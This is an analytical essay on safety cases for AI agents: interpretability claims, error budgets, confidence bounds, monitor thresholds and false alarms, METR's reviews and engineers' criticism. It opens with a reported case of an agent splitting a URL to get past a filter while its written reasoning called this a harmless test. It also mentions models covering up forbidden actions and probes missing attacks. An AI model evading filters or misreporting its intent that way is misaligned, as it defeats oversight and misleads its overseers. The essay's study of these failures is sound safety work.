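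The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) that a Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a public web page although its rules forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the page's address into fragments to get past it. The agent's written reasoning presented this second attempt as a harmless test of the connection, but a natural language autoencoder indicated that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

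The autoencoder's output contradicted the agent's own account, and investigators could not have found that contradiction by reading the account alone. But the fragments of the address are also strong evidence, and they don't depend on a tool whose more specific statements are often false. Without the autoencoder, investigators would have been less sure what the agent intended, but they would still have known that it broke the rule.

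A safety argument could depend much more on interpretability if these other sources of evidence weakened. In 2025 Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 made frequent errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes and that its written reasoning revealed what it was trying to do. The August 2026 report no longer includes general unreliability among its main claims. If newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, looking inside them may become the main way to support Claim 1.

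### How far outside review goes

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but says it changed no conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

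A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, such as an argument that calls its conclusion "likely" only because each step is "likely". It is much less able to catch a mislabelled feature or a misleading evaluation, because the reviewers see only the developer's description of the result. Most errors that could affect the first check on an interpretability claim could therefore affect the review as well.

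METR had better access when it assessed a different part of the August report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the equivalent section of the February report, also drew on non-public evidence, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

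A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor, and a reviewer may have other reasons to accept the conclusion. We therefore can't infer from METR's agreement that risk is low how much doubt remains in any particular claim about the model's internals.

### What other developers have published

Other developers provide less material for this kind of analysis. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to expose misaligned behaviour. None of these methods requires a list of labelled mechanisms, though an auditor could use interpretability tools.

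Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also took part in a pilot assessment by METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its authorisation. Having one outside group assess several companies could make their arguments easier to compare, but it could also introduce the same mistake into all of them.

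### The criticism from safety engineers

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, have a more basic objection. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the methods that made safety cases useful. They say the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation doesn't justify using them for AI unless AI researchers also adopt the relevant techniques.

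Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. AI researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and often argue that the model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Firing birds at an engine is a useful test, but engineers trust the engine mainly because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm.

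They also criticise arguments that cite evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Such arguments omit the step where much of the doubt lies. One published AI argument, for example, gives evidence but no such explanation for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. In the coding agent's argument, the equivalent mistake would be to cite a feature's high test score as proof that the model has no other way to recognise a test.

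Some of this criticism applies to the August report. Claim 1 and several later claims rely on Anthropic not having seen the signs it would expect from a deceptive model. But the report also argues from the training process, lists specific pathways to harm and describes a review before internal deployment, so it relies on somewhat more than tests of a finished model.

The comparison with engines is also limited because engineers choose an engine's parts and know what each one is for, while a language model's mechanisms emerge during training. A developer can record every decision about data and training without knowing which mechanisms those decisions produced. Better records would reduce surprises, but the developer would still need tests or interpretability to find the rest.

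Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar worry in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

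A long list of interpretability claims could easily become paper safety. Forty labels with high scores look thorough, and few readers can check them. The list would probably be shorter if developers asked at the start of development which hazards each label should help control.

### When nobody is compiling the inventory

An argument that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would ideally rest on a complete inventory of its mechanisms. Two of the best-known teams working towards such inventories have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), written by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic.

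The Anthropic team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted to explain such behaviour. The team also wants to monitor activations directly, catch misalignment that models do not put into words, and predict how training will affect later behaviour.

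A complete inventory may still be possible despite the change. Lindsey presents it as a response to urgent needs and continues to support basic research on how models think. But these teams probably won't produce an inventory within the next year or two, so a developer who needs one by then would have to drop the coding agent's absence claims or support them in some other way.

The developer could replace the claim "the model has no sabotage mechanism" with "our monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts", which researchers could test without identifying every mechanism. If the monitor caught all 29 of 29 independent, representative attacks, they could be 95% confident that its detection rate was at least 90%. The safety argument would still need other safeguards for the up to 10% of attempts the monitor could miss, and a reason to think that the test attacks resemble those the model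 would really attempt.

Investigations need fewer claims about the model as a whole, but they can still lead to one. An analyst might correctly find that a feature contributed to an incident. If the developer then suppresses that feature and declares the problem solved, the declaration is another absence claim. Investigations also cover only misbehaviour that somebody has noticed.

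## Calculating an error budget

Anthropic's risk reports rate their claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so readers cannot calculate how much doubt is acceptable for each claim. To set an error budget, someone chooses a number for the highest probability of catastrophe they would tolerate, decides how much of it to allot to the interpretability argument, and divides that share among the claims the argument needs.

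### From a tolerable risk to a single claim

A catastrophe could happen even though the safety argument is sound, or it could happen because the argument is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) expresses the total as a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

The paper applies this to the Large Hadron Collider. The safety argument for an earlier collider contained a significant flaw that experts missed at the time. Suppose only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious error, and a flawed argument leaves a 0.15% chance of disaster. The second term is then 1.5 in 10 million, or about 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, however small the first term is.

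A developer can rearrange the sum to find how much doubt an argument may carry:

doubt allowed = (tolerable probability − share reserved for other causes) / chance of catastrophe if the argument is false

Suppose the coding agent's developer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over the agent's whole deployment and reserves half of it for causes the interpretability argument does not address. That leaves 0.05% for the possibility that the argument is false. If it is false, there is a 10% chance that the agent attempts serious sabotage and a 10% chance that code review and access limits fail to stop it, so the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The probability that the argument is false can therefore be at most 0.05% / 1% = 5%. Divided equally among 40 claims, this allows each a 0.125% chance of being false, which matches the earlier requirement of about 99.87% confidence per claim.

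| Tolerable probability of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if the argument is false | Doubt allowed in the argument | Doubt allowed per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.005% | 1 in 800,000 |

Removing the code review and access limits would move the developer from the top row to the one below it. But the developer has to estimate how well these safeguards work when the argument is false, when they may be less effective than usual. For example, a monitor built on the same wrong labels as the argument could also fail in that case.

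The shares don't have to be equal. By the sum of doubts, any division that adds up to 5% is safe. If three absence claims get 1% each because they are harder to support, the other 37 claims share the remaining 2%, or about 1 in 1,850 each. The budget also needs room for doubts that look too small to list, because they can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated code checker that leaves the cases it can't settle for a person to review, where "10 might be OK, but not 100".

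*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how engineers moved risk between safeguards in this way during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim about a simpler hardware backup. The existence of that backup made it defensible to relax the target after missing it, which would otherwise look suspicious. Extensive testing later supported the relaxed figure.

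### Safety standards and who sets the target

Established standards also require more evidence where the stakes are higher. Bloomfield and Rushby list the levels, from most to least demanding, as A to E for software in commercial aircraft (DO-178C), 4 to 1 for programmable electronics (IEC 61508) and D to A for cars (ISO 26262). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) equates IEC 61508's level 4 with a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per demand.

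The coding agent's allowance of 1 in 800 limits the doubt about each claim, whereas level 4 limits how often a system fails, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that the allowance is lenient. Bishop and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 has no requirement for how confident anyone must be that a system meets its level. A useful target for AI would need both a maximum failure rate and a required level of confidence that the system meets it.

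A target for AI would also need to account for how much people use the system. Aviation's best-known target, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, comes from the requirement that no such failure should be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes. A million copies of an AI model running all year would accumulate nearly 9 billion hours and, at the aviation rate, cause about nine catastrophes. The target should therefore cover all copies of a model together, over a stated period.

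In aviation and nuclear power, regulators decide whether a system is safe enough to operate. No regulator appears to have set a numerical target for catastrophes from frontier AI, so developers in effect choose their own. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who write a safety case for their own system are prone to motivated reasoning, and recommend that outsiders look for weaknesses in it. Motivated reasoning could also affect the choice of target, because a developer profits from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. A public body should therefore probably choose the tolerable probability, before anyone knows how low a probability the safety case can support. The developer, who knows the system best, could then propose how to divide that probability among the claims in the safety case.

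### Why 95% confidence guarantees about 5%

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the coding agent's safeguards fail on at most 1 in 10,000 serious sabotage attempts. The assessor can't simply use 1 in 10,000 as the failure probability, or add a safety margin to it, because there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. Bishop and colleagues calculated what failure probability the assessor can guarantee.

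Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the doubt about that claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the safeguards fail with probability at most y. With probability x the claim is false. The assessor has not said how bad things are in that case, so in the worst case the safeguards always fail. Adding the two possibilities gives

failure probability ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

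With x at 5% and y at 0.01%, the limit is 5.01%, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If the assessor had claimed with the same confidence that the safeguards never fail, the limit would still be 5%. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000.

This is a very pessimistic starting point, and experience can improve it quickly. In one of the paper's examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the guaranteed limit is about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, it drops to about 0.057%, because a system that nearly always failed would have failed by then. The limit never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many successes follow, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all.

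The improvement requires tests that represent real use and a perfect way of recognising failures. Fifty harmless coding tasks would not count as 50 demands if the agent sabotages code only when it sees a rare opportunity. Test results may also be correlated, since an agent that recognises every test could pass all of them for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* allows for such correlation. Confidence then levels off below certainty, even for a system that might be perfect. If perfection is ruled out, a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence.

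### Backup claims

The worst case is so bad because the assessor has no limit on the harm if the main claim is false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, suggests adding "backup claims", such as that an aircraft's accident rate is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the argument for 1 in 10 million is wrong. If z is the limit in the backup claim, the bound becomes

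failure probability ≤ (1 − x)y + xz

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example with 99% confidence that a risk is at most one in a billion, and a backup limit of 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The combined limit is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the main claim but 1,000 times better than the 1% limit without the backup.

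For the coding agent, suppose the developer can show that isolated test environments and human code review would stop 99% of sabotage attempts even if every interpretability claim were false. The guaranteed limit then falls from 5.01% to about 0.06%. Strengthening the main claim from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion, at the same 95% confidence, would lower it further only to 0.05%. A developer with time for one more study should therefore probably study these backup safeguards.

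Backup claims can be wrong too. If the assessor is only 90% sure of the backup claim, and safeguards might always fail when it is false, the limit rises to about 0.55%. The backup also helps little if it depends on the same labels as the main claim. Backup claims are most useful early in deployment, when there is hardly any operating record, because a long record of safe operation eventually rules out the bad cases they protect against. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the early bounds.

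### How many labels to check

The budget of 0.125% per claim is easy to write down, but a developer also has to show that the labels meet it. One way is to draw labels at random and check each one carefully. If a share r of all labels is wrong, the chance that n random labels are all correct is (1 − r)^n. To make this chance no more than δ, the developer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − r)

With r at 0.125% and δ at 5%, analysts must check about 2,400 labels and find no errors. At half an hour per label, the work would take 1,200 hours, which a small team could manage in a few months. If the analysts find one wrong label, they need a sample of about 3,800 to support the same conclusion, and if they find two, they need about 5,000.

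This assumes that the check is reliable. If the analysts overlook a fifth of wrong labels, they need to check about 3,000 labels instead of 2,400. They may also reject correct labels. If they wrongly rejected only 1 correct label in 1,000, they would have a 9% chance of getting through 2,400 correct labels without a rejection. An automatic judge with 95% accuracy would reject about 120 of the 2,400, and people would have to review each rejection.

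A random sample also measures the error rate of the whole dictionary, but the safety case depends on 40 particular labels. Labels such as "intends to mislead" are probably harder to get right than labels such as "French text", so the error rate among the 40 could be much higher. The developer could restrict the sample to labels of similar difficulty, but there may not be 2,400 of them. Claims that a mechanism is absent need a different kind of evidence, because there is no list of overlooked mechanisms to sample from.

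### A separate budget for alarms

A company could have 40 perfectly labelled features and still be unable to use them as monitors because they would raise too many false alarms. Suppose it runs one monitor on each feature, its model gives a billion responses a month, and it can tolerate a total of five false alarms a month. A limit this low would suit a rule like Grosse's, under which the company withdraws the model after more than a few alarms. The monitors make 40 billion checks a month, so the false alarm rate per check can be at most 5 / 40 billion, or 1.25 in 10 billion.

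A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce four million alarms a month. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the company would need about 2,000 full-time reviewers. The company also couldn't confirm before release that its monitors met the stricter limit. By the formula used for the labels, it would have to run each monitor on about 24 billion harmless responses, or two years of traffic, without an alarm.

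An error budget should specify whether its false-alarm rate applies to each check or to each task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten independent checks. A company that pays for every interrupted task should therefore set its budget per task, even if the monitor scores every response.

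Setting a threshold also requires data. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms below 5%. In one of Gao's four experiments only 23 such cases were available, so the method did not set a threshold, which is better than choosing one anyway and reporting that it raised no alarms.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more harmful cases. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a probe that reads a large language model's activations at every token to detect help with cyberattacks. They set one threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and a higher one to flag at most 1%. They tested both on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones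 about cybersecurity.

| Result on single requests | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 21.3% | 32.4% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.0% |

The stricter setting cut false alarms by about two-thirds, but the probe missed 50% more harmful requests. Both thresholds exceeded their intended limits on these requests, although harmless questions about hacking are a hard test.

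The probe did much better in other tests. On long conversations like those in its training data, the 5% setting caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. If each session contained 100 responses, the 0.09% rate would mean about one false alarm per 110,000 responses. That is low for sessions of up to a million tokens, but it's still about 70,000 times the budget for the 40 monitors.

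Missed alarms matter more when attackers can keep trying. Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker that targeted 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. With the probe at its 5% setting, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 behaviours. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could adapt to the probe might do better.

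Gao's results show why an overall accuracy score cannot replace these measurements. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. One of Gao's monitors, meant to predict when an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% setting, however, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such instructions. Other monitors had thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 10%, but they raised false alarms on 19% to 20% of the test cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and treats the sample as too small for firm conclusions, but a safety case that quoted only the AUROC of 0.92 would still have been misleading.

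### Fewer and weaker claims

If the coding agent's argument needed 10 claims instead of 40, we could allow 0.5% doubt in each, and showing that labels met this limit would take about 600 error-free checks instead of 2,400. Deleting a claim from the document helps only if the argument no longer depends on it.

Redesigning the system can remove the need for a claim. If the agent has no access to production servers, the safety case doesn't need a claim about whether the agent intends to damage them.

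A weaker claim can give a better guarantee than a stronger one because people can be more confident in it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a safeguard fails at most 1 time in 10,000, 99% confident that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000, and 99.9% confident that it fails at most 1 time in 100. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, these claims guarantee failure probabilities of at most 5%, 1.1% and 1.1% respectively. Weakening the claim further would eventually stop helping, since even certainty that the safeguard fails at most 1 time in 10 would only guarantee a failure probability of at most 10%.

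### Evidence that could have turned out differently

More evidence for each claim also helps, but repeating a successful test adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as a ratio. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence already in hand and E₂ the new evidence, then

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

New evidence helps most if it would be surprising given only the old evidence, but expected if the claim is true. For example, suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in a label after reading the texts that activate the feature. Reading another batch of similar texts would give a good result 99% of the time if the label is right and 90% if it is wrong, so a good result raises confidence only to 95.4%. Suppressing the feature might also give a good result 99% of the time if the label is right, but only 20% if it is wrong. A good result would then raise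 confidence from 95% to 98.9%.

Even after the better test, the remaining doubt is more than eight times the allowed 0.125%. Further tests could reduce it to that level if they failed for different reasons, but in the beta-factor model, shared causes of error quickly remove this advantage.

### Monitoring in stages

A company can reduce false alarms without making its probe much stricter by sending everything the probe flags to a classifier that uses more computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes this arrangement, noting that a false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computation but goes unnoticed by users. In its experiments, the combination did better than either method alone at a range of computing budgets, probably because the two made different kinds of mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites similar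 work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

In the example with 40 monitors, the probes send four million harmless responses a month to the classifier. If the classifier wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of them, about 4,000 reach human reviewers, or roughly 130 a day. The reviewers can keep false alarms to five a month if they wrongly confirm no more than about 1 in 800. People can measure the error rate each stage needs, whereas nobody could have tested before release whether a single monitor met a false alarm rate of 1.25 in 10 billion.

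This calculation assumes that the stages make independent errors, but the probe and the classifier may both flag the same harmless response. The later stages also cannot recover anything the probe missed. If the probe catches 79% of harmful requests, and the classifier and the reviewers each catch 95% of what reaches them, the system catches about 71%. The company should therefore set the probe's threshold as low as its computing capacity allows and let the later stages remove the false alarms.

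### Proofs about what a model does

A formal proof could remove much of the doubt about whether an explanation is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every possible input, but this takes far too long for larger models. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the model's mechanism to cover many inputs at once.

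A poor explanation in a proof only lowers the accuracy that the proof guarantees, whereas a false label in an ordinary safety case can support a false conclusion. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that explanations more faithful to the model gave tighter guarantees.

The main obstacle was approximation error. To shorten a proof, the researchers ignored parts of the model's weights that looked like noise, and then had to allow for the largest error this could cause. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each with an error of up to one unit in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 10 units. Without proof that they cancel, the researchers would have to allow for 100. In a deep network the errors can also grow from layer to layer, until the guarantee is useless. The same problem arises when adding up doubts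 about the claims in a safety case without knowing how those doubts are related.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu and colleagues revised the explanation of networks trained on group operations and turned it into a proof. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on one group, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. It also ran about three times as fast as checking every input.

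These networks are tiny compared with a coding agent, and their tasks have exact right answers. Making proofs easier to write would help, but it would not by itself make the approximation errors cancel. It also could not supply the precise definition of sabotage that a proof would require. For now, proofs seem more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the access controls that keep the agent away from production servers, because engineers can state exactly what that software must never allow.
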